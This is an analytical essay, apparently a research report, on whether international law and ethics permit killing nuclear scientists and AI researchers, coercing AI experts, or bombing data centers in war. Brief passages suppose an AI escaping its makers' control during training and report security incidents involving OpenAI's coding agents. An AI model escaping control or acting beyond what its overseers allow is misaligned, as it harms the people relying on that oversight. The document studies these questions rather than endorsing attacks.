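Under the test Schmitt proposed in 2004, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities if she performs "an indispensable function in making possible the application of force" against the enemy. In unclear cases, he would lean toward finding direct participation. Otherwise, he argues, soldiers will lose respect for a law that shields people closely involved in attacks on them. He also thinks this approach gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. The ICRC would treat the civilian as protected in such cases.

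Schmitt's argument about incentives does not work for a scientist whose government won't let her leave. His test also requires an attacker to know who is indispensable, and the Allied physicists misjudged this in Heisenberg's case.

### The arguments over June 2025

Israel's military said that all the scientists it had killed were "key factors in the development of Iranian nuclear weapons." Israel argues that the civilians among them worked on developing and assembling nuclear weapons for SPND, part of Iran's defense ministry. It says they all had exceptional and necessary expertise and were using it so that Iran could deploy nuclear weapons against Israel, which would have had a pivotal effect on the conflict. This resembles the extreme case in the ICRC's footnote, but there the ICRC only reports that some experts had doubts about such cases and does not establish an exception for them.

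Schmitt, writing five days after the first strikes, said he lacked the facts to decide. He wanted to know how advanced the program was, what each scientist was doing and how critical that work was, whether the scientists understood its purpose, and whether Iran could deliver a weapon. On public information alone, he leaned toward thinking the killings complied with the law of armed conflict. He was sure some scholars he respected would disagree.

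Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the killings war crimes. It identifies many of the victims by their university posts, such as the head of nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University, and says that most of those Israel assassinated were not engaged in military operations at the time. It also argues that Iran's nuclear program was peaceful and under international inspection.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. Someone with a university post may still have worked on weapons. The day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Ministry also claims that Israel could not lawfully target military commanders away from the fighting, but the law allows an enemy to attack soldiers who are off duty. Whether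 an enemy may attack a civilian, however, does depend on what the civilian is doing at the time.

*Targeted Killing of Iranian Scientists During the 2025 Twelve-Day Armed Conflict* (2026), by two scholars at an Iranian university, applies the ICRC's tests and also concludes that the scientists kept their protection. It would require definitive proof that a scientist had an immediate, operational military role. That is stricter than the ICRC's standard, under which an attacker needs only as much certainty as the circumstances reasonably allow. The article also argues that present law has a gap and calls for a new treaty to protect scientists in war.

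Zwanenburg concludes that the killings seem to have been unlawful because the scientists were civilians whose work did not meet the causation test. He acknowledges that some states and commentators find the ICRC's reading too strict. Israel's High Court took a broader approach in a case on targeted killings, but it did not consider civilian scientists. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, say that deliberately killing the scientists was a war crime. In their view, the deaths could be lawful only as incidental harm in an attack on a military objective.

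The ICRC's narrow reading is better supported. It fits the ordinary meaning of "direct", and most of the experts who spoke about nuclear scientists in 2006 agreed with it. The wider reading is most persuasive when one person's work could decide a war. Even then, an attacker would need evidence about that person, not just about the program.

### Five scientists

Suppose a country at war has a nuclear program that employs five civilian scientists, none of whom is helping to prepare a specific attack. The narrow and wider readings differ most clearly about two of them, the bomb designer and the coerced scientist.

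| Scientist | Narrow reading (ICRC) | Wider reading (Parks and Schmitt) |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb designer | Protected, because design is indirect; some experts doubted this in extreme cases | Probably a target if her work is critical and the program is well advanced |
| Enrichment engineer at an inspected plant | Protected | Protected unless there is good evidence that she plays a key part in making a bomb |
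| University physicist | Protected | Protected if she does general research, even if the program uses it |
| Coerced scientist | Protected, but only because the work is indirect | A target if a willing scientist doing the same work would be |
| Scientist unaware of the purpose | Protected | Probably protected |

The enrichment engineer's work is further removed from any explosion than the designer's, and her plant may be making reactor fuel. Dumont and Budelmann think that enriching uranium to 60 percent suggests a military purpose, since power stations usually need only 3 to 5 percent. They use this to argue that the plant may be a lawful target, but they still regard its staff as civilians.

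The university physicist fails the nexus test. Schmitt would protect her even if her findings helped the program, because she did not do the research in order to produce or use a weapon. If she also spent one day a week solving problems for the warhead team, she would be in the designer's position on that day.

Coercion makes little difference to whether a scientist takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC says that civilians who are forced to take part can still lose their protection, because the nexus test depends on the purpose of the act. It makes an exception for people with no physical freedom of action, such as a prisoner whom soldiers hold in front of them as a shield. This exception does not cover a scientist who works because the police have threatened his family, since he still chooses what to do at his desk. Schmitt agrees that a coerced weapons researcher can be a direct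 participant. McMahan would treat the threats as a reason for restraint, so the wider legal reading is harsher than his moral view.

Whether a scientist knows what her work is for matters more. The ICRC gives the example of a driver who keeps his protection from attack because he does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. Schmitt tends to agree, though he finds it hard to imagine someone helping to design a nuclear weapon without realizing it. A more plausible case is a metallurgist making a part that her managers say is for a power station. An attacker looking at purchase orders and staff lists might be unable to tell her from a colleague who knew the truth.

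### How long protection is lost

The ICRC reads "for such time" in Article 51(3) as the duration of each hostile act, including preparation for it and travel to and from it. Afterward the civilian regains protection, even if she has committed such acts many times before. Lawyers call this the revolving door. The ICRC defends it by arguing that an attacker cannot reliably predict whether a particular civilian will take part again.

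One expert at the 2006 meeting applied this to arms workers, arguing that even if their work counted as direct participation, the enemy could attack them individually only while they were in the factory, where they were already exposed to attacks on the building. To justify killing a designer asleep at home, an attacker therefore has to show both that design is direct participation and that her participation continues overnight.

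A defender of the wider reading could answer that designing a warhead is one continuous act lasting months. This resembles the view that soldiers may attack people who make improvised bombs even when those people are away from their workshops. But even a continuous act ends when the designer leaves the program, and she would then regain her protection regardless of what she still knew.

### Scientists in the armed forces

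A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target at all times, whether or not she takes a direct part in hostilities, unless she has surrendered, is a prisoner, or is too badly wounded to fight. Membership usually depends on whether the state has formally enlisted her. A civilian employee of a defense ministry normally remains a civilian, however important her work. The ICRC would treat her as a member without formal enlistment only if the state gave her a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities.

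Zwanenburg wrote in June 2025 that nobody had claimed the dead scientists were members of Iran's armed forces. Israel has since said it also targeted military scientists who served in the regular army and the emergency command. If that is correct, those scientists were lawful targets even at home, although Israel still had to limit the harm to their families and neighbors.

The legal difference between a military officer and a civilian can look arbitrary when they design the same warhead at neighboring desks. Parks argued that a government should not be able to make a military job immune from attack by giving it to a civilian. But an expert at the 2006 meeting noted that putting the civilian in the officer's category, unless her government enlisted her, would make her a fighter without a soldier's legal privileges. An enemy that captured her could then prosecute her for work that it could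 not lawfully punish the officer for doing.

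## Whether the reasoning about nuclear scientists applies to AI researchers

No philosopher, lawyer or strategist appears to have published a serious defense of killing AI researchers. The case for it, which deserves an answer, has to be built from arguments about nuclear scientists.

Meisels argues in *Assassination* that some weapons scientists are morally liable to attack. If that is right, it is hard to see why a few hundred people in a rival country should be exempt when they are close to building an AI system that could decide a war, or that nobody could control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, describes how fast the danger might then grow. A company with an AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the company would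 complete a decade of AI development in a year. It might then speed up military innovation of every kind, and a rival that had waited might never catch up.

*Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) comes closest in print to this argument. Written just after Israel's strikes on Iranian scientists, it describes AI experts as likewise "few in number and great in military value." Frazier uses the comparison to argue that the American government should consider guarding them, perhaps with a voluntary program modeled on witness protection.

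*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses bombing data centers and spying on AI companies' staff, but its escalation ladder does not include killing those staff. The best-known person to have killed people over technology in general was the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, whose targets included computer scientists. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* recalls his 17-year mail-bombing campaign. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one reader called it "an impoverished mental model" to think that killing an AI company's chief executive would gain time.

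### What the work is for

Frazier accepts that AI experts differ from nuclear weapons scientists, who typically work for a state and only on weapons. AI experts mostly work for private companies, on technology with both commercial and military uses.

Under the legal test of belligerent nexus, an act must be designed to help one side in a conflict by harming the other. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that American forces used military intelligence platforms containing Anthropic's model Claude to select targets in Iran. An engineer who had helped train Claude was trying to improve it for every customer, most of whom were not at war. Even Schmitt, who interprets the rule more broadly than the ICRC does, would protect her. In a passage he quotes for the Lieber Institute, he wrote that a participant must know that her help is indispensable to "a discrete hostile act or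 series of related acts," and someone improving next year's model has no such act in mind.

In writing about Iran's nuclear scientists, the philosopher Don Howard treats technical experts as legitimate targets if their country is in an armed conflict and they are directly involved in developing weapons. Most AI researchers meet neither condition.

AI researchers would be much more comparable to nuclear scientists if a government took over their work. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes and opposes a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. People who joined it would know its purpose, so they would be in roughly the position of the civilian bomb designer, whom the ICRC protects and Parks would not. Many of the project's top researchers would also have to be Chinese nationals, so a Chinese attack on the staff would kill China's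 own citizens.

If the fear is instead that nobody will be able to control the system, the researchers don't mean to harm anyone. A disaster that would kill them along with everyone else is not designed to help their side, so there is no belligerent nexus.

A researcher who thinks her company's project has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and carries on anyway resembles someone who drives a heavy truck through a town knowing that the brakes may fail. McMahan would hold the driver morally responsible for the danger, and so possibly liable to attack, even though he intends no harm. Garren would not allow a state to kill the researcher, because he requires an intention to harm. The analogy with nuclear scientists therefore has some force on McMahan's view, but an attacker would still have to show that the danger is real and that killing her would reduce it.

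### From a training method to a death

Suppose a researcher discovers a more efficient way to train models. Before anyone dies in a war as a result, her company has to adopt the method and pay for a training run, a defense ministry has to buy the model, officers have to build it into a weapon or an intelligence system, and a commander has to act on its output. Any of them may refuse. Dawn reports, for example, that Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand to lift its restrictions on the military's use of Claude. The researcher's contribution fails the ICRC's test, under which an act must cause the harm in one step, because several steps separate her discovery from any deaths.

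An AI that escaped its makers' control might cause harm with fewer intervening human decisions than a nuclear weapon requires. If it escaped during training, no commander would have to give an order, and the engineers who started the training run would be closer to the harm than a bomb designer is to a nuclear explosion. This strengthens the moral case against the engineers but doesn't change the legal answer, because the nexus to hostilities would still be missing.

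### Whether anyone is indispensable

Frazier's evidence that a few people matter enormously is mostly about money and reputation. He cites a claim that Meta offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He also cites how quickly OpenAI's chief executive returned after the board dismissed him, because the staff thought nobody else could lead the company as effectively.

A company may pay $100 million for a researcher who puts it a few months ahead of a competitor, so an offer that large doesn't show that the field would stall without her. Such offers show how easily expertise can move between companies. Researchers also publish many of their methods, so a rival can learn a good deal without hiring anyone.

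*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI development is limited more by chips than by researchers, and it compares the chips to enriched uranium. Leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers, and the computing used to train a model has a correlation of more than 95 percent with its performance on standard tests. The correlation doesn't show that researchers are unimportant, since people still have to design the training, but it suggests that a company would recover sooner from losing ten researchers than from losing its chips.

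Some knowledge is hard to replace because nobody has written it down. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, who worries that when people stop moving between countries, this "tacit layer" stops moving too. An attacker who killed a whole team might destroy such knowledge, but the victims would include many people who had each contributed only a little, and Fabre would say that most of them were not liable.

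The number of developers also matters, because Israel was trying to stop one Iranian program, whereas several American and Chinese companies are building frontier AI. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies would build a dangerous system in 24, 25 and 27 months. If an attacker killed enough people at the leading company to delay it by six months, the first dangerous system would arrive only one month later, from the second company. To gain the full six months, the attacker would have to delay all three. The attack would be more useful to a government that fears one particular rival than to one that fears losing control of AI, since any company's system could pose that danger.

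*Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) suggests that states try to kill scientists out of desperation, when they see no military or diplomatic way to deal with a threat to their existence. A state that fears a foreign AI project can usually still try to negotiate or to restrict the supply of chips. If AI progress suddenly became much faster, the state might run out of time for such measures, but that would not make any researcher liable to attack.

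### When AI does the research

AI companies now use their own systems to do part of their research, which could make their researchers less useful as targets. OpenAI, for example, uses coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming and research tasks with limited supervision. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August these agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that the value of this use has recently been growing at that rate.

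OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Length of task for a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

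In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of the team's headcount (four people on a team of ten), or 30 percent of its computing, to keep its AI agents. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, but killing one member of such a team would probably slow it less than an attacker hoped.

However, automation could make the remaining human work more valuable. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. In September it said that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view in November that "humans are still central to AI development." If each researcher directs about three agents, killing a researcher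 interrupts about four workdays of effort a day instead of one. A colleague could take over her agents the next morning, but her judgment would be harder to replace.

Automation therefore probably makes most researchers less useful as targets, while making a few senior people more important. Those senior people can also stop the work. In the summer of 2026, after security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. An attacker who feared uncontrolled AI could easily kill someone who was trying to prevent the same outcome.

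OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, killing human researchers might do little to slow the research while leaving fewer people to supervise it.

### Seven jobs

The table assumes that two countries are at war and that all seven people are civilians on the unjust side. The legal column follows the ICRC's reading.

| Person | Functional account | Liability account | Legal test |
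|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer training a commercial model | Immune, because she makes a general product | Usually not liable; possibly liable if she knowingly plays a large part in creating a grave danger | Protected |
| Engineer adapting a model for a defense ministry | A target at work if she helps make weapons and no milder measure will do | Liable if her responsibility and contribution are large enough | Protected while doing general development; a target while preparing a specific operation |
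| Chip designer | Immune, unless she designs chips for weapons | Usually contributes too indirectly | Protected |
| Safety researcher | Immune | Not liable for a danger she is only reducing | Protected |
| Academic author | Immune | Rarely liable, and killing her would not undo the publication | Protected |
| Chief executive | Immune, unless she directs weapons work | Probably the most responsible, but killing her may not stop the project | Protected, unless she helps plan or direct military operations |
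| Data-center technician | Immune, unless she runs equipment for the fighting | Bears very little responsibility | Protected, unless she supports a specific operation |

The engineer at the defense ministry is the easiest to compare with a weapons scientist. If she spends a year teaching a model to recognize tanks, she is designing a weapon system, which the ICRC treats as indirect participation in hostilities. But adjusting the model tonight to find targets for tomorrow's air raid would be helping to prepare a specific attack, much like a civilian who loads the bombs. Schmitt's wider test might also allow the enemy to attack her during the year of development if the military could not use force in the same way without her.

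*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns technology companies that an "aggressive adversary" could claim that anyone refining a model used to identify military targets is taking a direct part in hostilities. It advises companies to say publicly what they will not do for governments. The warning is about what an adversary might argue and doesn't imply that the argument would be correct.

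Dawn asks whether an engineer would remain a target for as long as the military uses her software. Under the ICRC's interpretation, the engineer would not, because she regains protection from attack when her own participation in hostilities ends.

Frazier says it is unclear whether AI experts are civilians. Company employees who don't belong to the armed forces are civilians, but it is unclear whether some of them take a direct part in hostilities. Frazier also cites Parks's 1989 memorandum as concluding that targeting civilian scientists in key weapons posts would be unlawful, but Parks argued that it would be lawful in wartime.

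The chip designer and the academic are further from any particular harm. A designer of general-purpose chips supplies hospitals and game developers as well as armies, and may never learn who trains which models on them. She could still contribute more to AI progress than most people who train models, especially if few others could do her job. This is a problem for accounts that base liability on the size of a contribution, because her work may be both important and blameless. The academic is in the same position as the physicist who published her equations years before the bomb was built.

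Whether the reasoning about nuclear scientists applies to a safety researcher depends on what the attacker fears. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, she is working to reduce it, and killing her could make a catastrophe more likely. If the attacker fears that a rival government will use a powerful AI to dominate others, her work might look like part of the threat, because a government can't rely on a weapon it can't control. She may then bear some responsibility if she knows of an unjust plan and her work helps carry it out. But if the attacker faces both dangers, killing her would reduce one and increase the other. An old list of model builders might also include people who now do safety research. EconoTimes reports that measured contributions to safety work at OpenAI rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly because staff moved over from other research.

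Chief executives decide what to build and how much risk to accept, so they most resemble the United Fruit executives whom McMahan thought liable. But he allowed an attack on those executives only if it would have prevented the coup. An AI company whose chief executive dies still has its chips, its model weights and a board that can appoint someone else. The successor might be less cautious, and the staff might be angry enough to work faster. The chief executive's greater responsibility is not enough to justify killing her unless her death would stop the project.

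The technician probably bears the least responsibility of the seven. She replaces failed parts and keeps the cooling running, and may not know which models the machines are training. Yet she is more likely than the others to be inside if someone bombs the building, and the attacker may count her death as incidental harm. A government that wouldn't consider assassinating researchers could still kill many technicians by bombing data centers.

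### Coercion short of killing

Governments already restrict and compete for individual AI experts without killing them. The legal rule of distinction barely covers such measures, but the moral idea behind it still applies. If it is wrong to kill someone who has done nothing to become liable, it is also wrong to deliberately ruin or imprison her to pressure her government. The smaller the harm, the less responsible a person needs to be before harming her can be justified.

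A government should ask whether a measure against a researcher responds to something she has done or merely makes use of her. It should also ask whether the measure denies her an advantage or violates a right. A foreign engineer has no general right to a job in California, but she does have a right not to be locked up because her skills are valuable.

Hiring a rival's researchers deprives it of the same expertise as killing them would, and leaves the researchers better off. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. In 2025, about 30 Chinese AI researchers were working in the United States for every one who had gone the other way. If the American government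 is worried about Chinese AI, it therefore seems to have an unusually mild option, which it has been making harder to use.

Freezing the assets of an engineer who knowingly builds weapons for an aggressor responds to her own conduct, and may be justified even if she is far from liable to be killed. Sanctioning everyone who has ever worked for the same company isn't a response to what each person did. A government that sanctions an AI researcher should also consider who else might use its list, because publishing names can expose people to worse harm. Abbasi made this complaint about the documents that identified Iranian scientists.

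In September 2026 China announced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It had already been restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. InternetUA, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's permission for even short trips abroad. Chinese officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

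These restrictions are imposed on researchers by their own government, which wants them to stay, so they are not coercion against a rival's staff. They still show how the principle of discrimination applies when nobody is killed. An executive who knows valuable secrets has at least some connection to the danger that worries Beijing, but her ten-year-old son has none. If the government restricts him to make sure she comes back, it is using a child as security for his mother's behavior. Human rights law generally lets people leave any country, including their own. A state may limit this right by law when national security requires it, but that exception is much easier to apply to the executive than to the child.

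Frazier raises the idea of stopping researchers from going home, without endorsing it. Research from the Hoover Institution found that about a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek had spent time at American academic institutions. Frazier infers that the United States could have delayed the company by monitoring those 50 or so people and impeding their return to China. But when they were students, nobody could have known that they would one day work on an important model. To be sure of stopping them, the government would have had to hold back many other students who had done nothing to justify it and never would. Like McMahan's five-year-old boy, those students would have lost their freedom because of a prediction.

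Broad restrictions aimed at a few leading experts also tend to miss them. Li expects elite researchers, founders and executives to keep crossing borders because they have the money and contacts, while students and mid-career engineers may find it harder. The burden may then fall mainly on people who had little to do with the danger.

A state may arrest an engineer whom it reasonably suspects of stealing secrets, provided she gets a fair trial. That does not justify holding her to slow down her employer or to trade her for someone else. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud. Days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It held them for almost three years and freed them within hours of Meng's release. Canada called their detention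 arbitrary, and China denied that the cases were linked. None of the three was an AI researcher, but a government could do the same to one. During a war, a state may intern enemy civilians on its territory only if its security makes this absolutely necessary, and it may never take hostages.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions "extorted insiders" among the ways a state might sabotage a rival's AI project. Someone threatens an insider, who may have done nothing wrong, or her family until she damages her employer's work. If her own government catches her, she may go to prison. This is a serious wrong even if nobody dies, because it forces her to risk her freedom for a cause that isn't hers. Threats of violence are worse. The law of armed conflict forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorize civilians, so if a state at war may not kill a group of civilian researchers, it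 also may not threaten to kill them to frighten them out of their jobs.

Coercion can also drive away the people a government wants to keep. Bloomberg's report suggests that China's travel rules may force ambitious AI specialists to choose early in their careers between staying at home and going abroad. Frazier fears that attacks on American researchers would lead others to leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. A rival might gain from that, but the researchers who emigrated could use their knowledge to keep building the same systems elsewhere.

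## When a data center becomes a military objective

Buildings have no rights, so the questions about knowledge and responsibility that complicate attacks on people don't apply to them. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." This definition is also customary law, so it binds states that never ratified the Protocol. Every other object is civilian, and there is no intermediate category for dual-use objects.

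### The two conditions

An object's nature is its permanent character. A bomber contributes to military action even in a hangar, but an ordinary commercial data center has no military character. Location matters if the site itself is important to military operations, so a data center inside a military base might qualify. Most disputes concern use, which is what the object does now, and purpose, which is what the enemy intends to do with it later.

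Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which Schmitt wrote with Klaudia Klonowska in March 2026, applies the test to cloud computing. A data center contributes effectively if it processes military intelligence, helps plan operations or powers military AI, but not if it only stores personnel records for civilians such as US Army Corps of Engineers park rangers.

Klonowska and Schmitt think many objects will meet this first condition, but lawyers disagree about how close the link to the fighting must be. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (Gill, Geiß and colleagues, 2017), a study for the International Law Association, requires a "proximate nexus between the object and the fighting."

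The second condition, that the attacker gain a concrete military advantage, excludes more than the first. A speculative advantage does not count, and neither does a political, economic or psychological one. Gill and colleagues give the example of the cables and routers that carry internet traffic. Armed forces use them all the time, but if an attacker destroys one, the network sends the data another way, so the attacker may gain nothing. In that case, the cable or router was a civilian object.

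Cloud companies also keep copies of data in several places, and lawyers disagree about how this affects the military advantage of destroying one copy. Klonowska and Schmitt think it still gives a definite but small advantage. UNIDIR says an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that destroying one server may not give the required advantage if the same information is stored elsewhere. Their view fits the treaty's wording best, because the existence of other copies is one of the "circumstances ruling at the time". An attacker who could destroy all the copies in one operation would have a better case for attacking.

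### Armed forces in the commercial cloud

Armed forces rent computing partly because their sensors now produce more data than their own servers can process. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* describes several similar arrangements. Microsoft and Amazon have worked with Britain's defense ministry since 2021 on StormCloud, a network that connects soldiers with commanders, drones and ships. NATO signed a deal with Google in November 2025. Under Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon provide computing to both Israel's armed forces and its financial sector.

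Data used in a war may be stored far from the fighting. Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, until the company cut off the unit's access in 2025.

Such a contract does not turn all of a company's buildings into military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt write for Just Security that the test is whether the building under attack itself serves the armed forces. The Pentagon, for example, requires cloud contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorizes another location. An Amazon data center abroad is therefore less likely to hold American military archives than the company's Pentagon contract might suggest. It is more likely to run AI for the armed forces, which want the computing close by in combat.

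Some armed forces keep their computing separate from civilian systems. South Korea has a dedicated data center for defense documents and operational plans, and Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, warn that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

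### When the attacker does not know

On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian. The US Defense Department long denied that customary law contained this rule, but its manual, as revised in 2023, presumes civilian status for objects as well as people. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, this change of position was the most striking part of that year's amendments.

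An attacker need not be certain that a data center is a military objective, but must make that judgment before striking. Klonowska and Schmitt would let the required confidence vary with the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Iranian state television said that Iran struck Amazon's data centers to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but the law does not allow an attack for that purpose.

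Cloud computing makes the necessary evidence hard to obtain. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, points out that providers move work between sites as demand changes and, for commercial and security reasons, hide what each site is doing. An outsider can rarely tell which programs are running in a particular building on a particular day. Buzatu considers it a mistake either to ignore military work whenever civilians share the building or to treat any data center with some military connection as a target. The presumption rules out the second mistake, even though it will sometimes protect a building that is helping the enemy.

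### One rack, one building, one company

Suppose an army rents one rack of servers in a building that contains thousands. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer interviewed by The Intercept (2026), the dominant legal view is that the entire building is then a military objective, provided that destroying it would give a definite advantage. Under this view, how much of the building the military uses affects only whether an attack would be disproportionate.

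The majority's rule applies to each building separately. Gill and colleagues define an object as a single structure, interpreted as narrowly as is reasonable, even if a word such as "school" or "factory" covers several structures. A campus with six separate data halls is therefore six objects, and if the army uses one hall, the other five remain civilian.

A minority that includes Schmitt would go further and treat the rest of a building as civilian if an attacker can identify the part in military use and hit only that part. Gill and colleagues object that this would give armies with precise weapons a stricter definition of a military objective than armies without them, although the law should apply equally to both. They would instead consider an army's abilities when deciding which precautions it must take.

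The two views usually lead to the same result for a bomb or drone attack, because fire spreads and blowing up one rack endangers the others. They differ more over cyber operations that could disable only the military's servers. Alcala and Nasu would separately assess a data center's building and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and software.

Moffet and Travers think that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even when the military does use it, because an explosion can't single out the military's servers unless they are housed separately. This is hard to reconcile with the majority view, which treats the whole building as a single military objective. The digital-rights group SMEX holds that data centers should not be lawful targets. The current definition of a military objective contains no such exemption, though states could agree on one.

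A 2026 dispute over Ukrainian strikes on Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, raised the question of whether a whole company can be a target. In July, drones struck two of its warehouses and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the sites supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. If that was true, the warehouses were making an effective contribution to military action. But Ukraine went on to hit more than twenty Wildberries sites and described the strikes as "long-range sanctions."

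Davit Khachatryan criticizes this reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026). The law of targeting applies to particular objects, not to whole companies as sanctions do. An attacker may sometimes assess the parts of an air defense network together because they perform one military function, but the warehouses have only their owner in common. Evidence about some sites can help an attacker draw conclusions about another, but Wildberries has roughly 200 major facilities, and an inference about all of them would require a great deal of current evidence. Khachatryan adds that Wildberries is a marketplace, and that a warehouse of electronics that any customer may order does not become a military supply depot just because some customers are soldiers.

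A cloud company is a harder case than a retailer because its data centers work together. If one fails, its work can move to another within minutes, so an attacker could compare them to the parts of an air defense network. But together they sell computing to the public. Because the work moves so easily, destroying one building may barely interrupt the military's programs, which also weakens the attacker's case on the second condition. Amazon's cloud business has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers. A rule that made the company the target would expose all of them to attack, including those in neutral countries.

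### Industries that pay for a war

The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most countries. Its manual, as quoted by Just Security, says the phrase means "the general prosecution of the war." On this interpretation, objects that sustain the enemy's war economy can be military objectives even if its armed forces never use them. Oil for export is the standard example, because the revenue helps pay for the fighting.

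Schmitt and most other commentators reject this view. Almost every productive business pays taxes, so the same reasoning could make most of an economy a target. The effect of lost revenue on the fighting also depends on markets, budgets and later decisions about what to buy. Gill and colleagues note that American practice has been inconsistent. During the Iran–Iraq War, the United States condemned the sinking of neutral tankers carrying oil exports, although both sides could have said they were cutting off the enemy's revenue.

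A refinery that supplies fuel to the army is different, because its use qualifies it as a military objective regardless of the revenue it earns. This distinction matters in Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* counts at least 40 strikes in that campaign in about the first half of 2026.

A frontier AI company might fall within the American doctrine if its profits or the productivity of its software helped sustain a war economy. The United States has more to lose from this doctrine than most countries because it has the leading developers that Epoch AI tracks. An enemy that bombed their data centers could cite the Pentagon's manual as justification. On the majority view, neither a company's taxes nor its contribution to economic growth would make its buildings military objectives.

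Economic damage might also pressure a government to give in. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal for claims from the two countries' war, wrote that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict." Schmitt thinks this was a mistake, and so do Gill and colleagues. If political pressure counted as a military advantage, an attacker could justify bombing almost anything the enemy valued.

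### Five uses of one data hall

In wartime, whether the enemy may treat a cloud company's data hall as a military objective depends on what the hall is being used for.

If the hall stores satellite images and intercepted messages for the army, it makes an effective contribution to military action. Whether destroying it would give a definite advantage depends partly on whether the army has copies elsewhere. A hall that holds the only accessible copy is a much clearer target than one of five halls holding the same data.

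The case for treating a data hall as a military objective is usually strongest when the hall runs a model that the army is using to choose targets or interpret intelligence. Destroying the hall would interrupt this work immediately, unless the company could quickly shift it to other chips. The hall becomes civilian again when the army moves its programs out and has no definite plan to return, so an attacker can't rely on last month's intelligence about how the hall is used.

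Klonowska and Schmitt also count data halls that train or update the enemy's military AI as military objectives. Such a hall is comparable to an arms factory. It may be a target even though the ICRC considers the engineers inside protected from direct attack. The military advantage of attacking it need not be immediate, but if the model needs another year of work and the war will probably end in a month, the attacker may have trouble showing that the advantage is more than speculative.

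If a data hall is training a general model for the public, the army isn't using it, and the possibility that soldiers might use the model later is not enough to make the hall a military objective. The attacker has to rely on the hall's purpose, meaning its intended future use. Klonowska and Schmitt require future military use to be almost certain. Gill and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty", which they place below the standard of proof in a criminal trial but far above conjecture.

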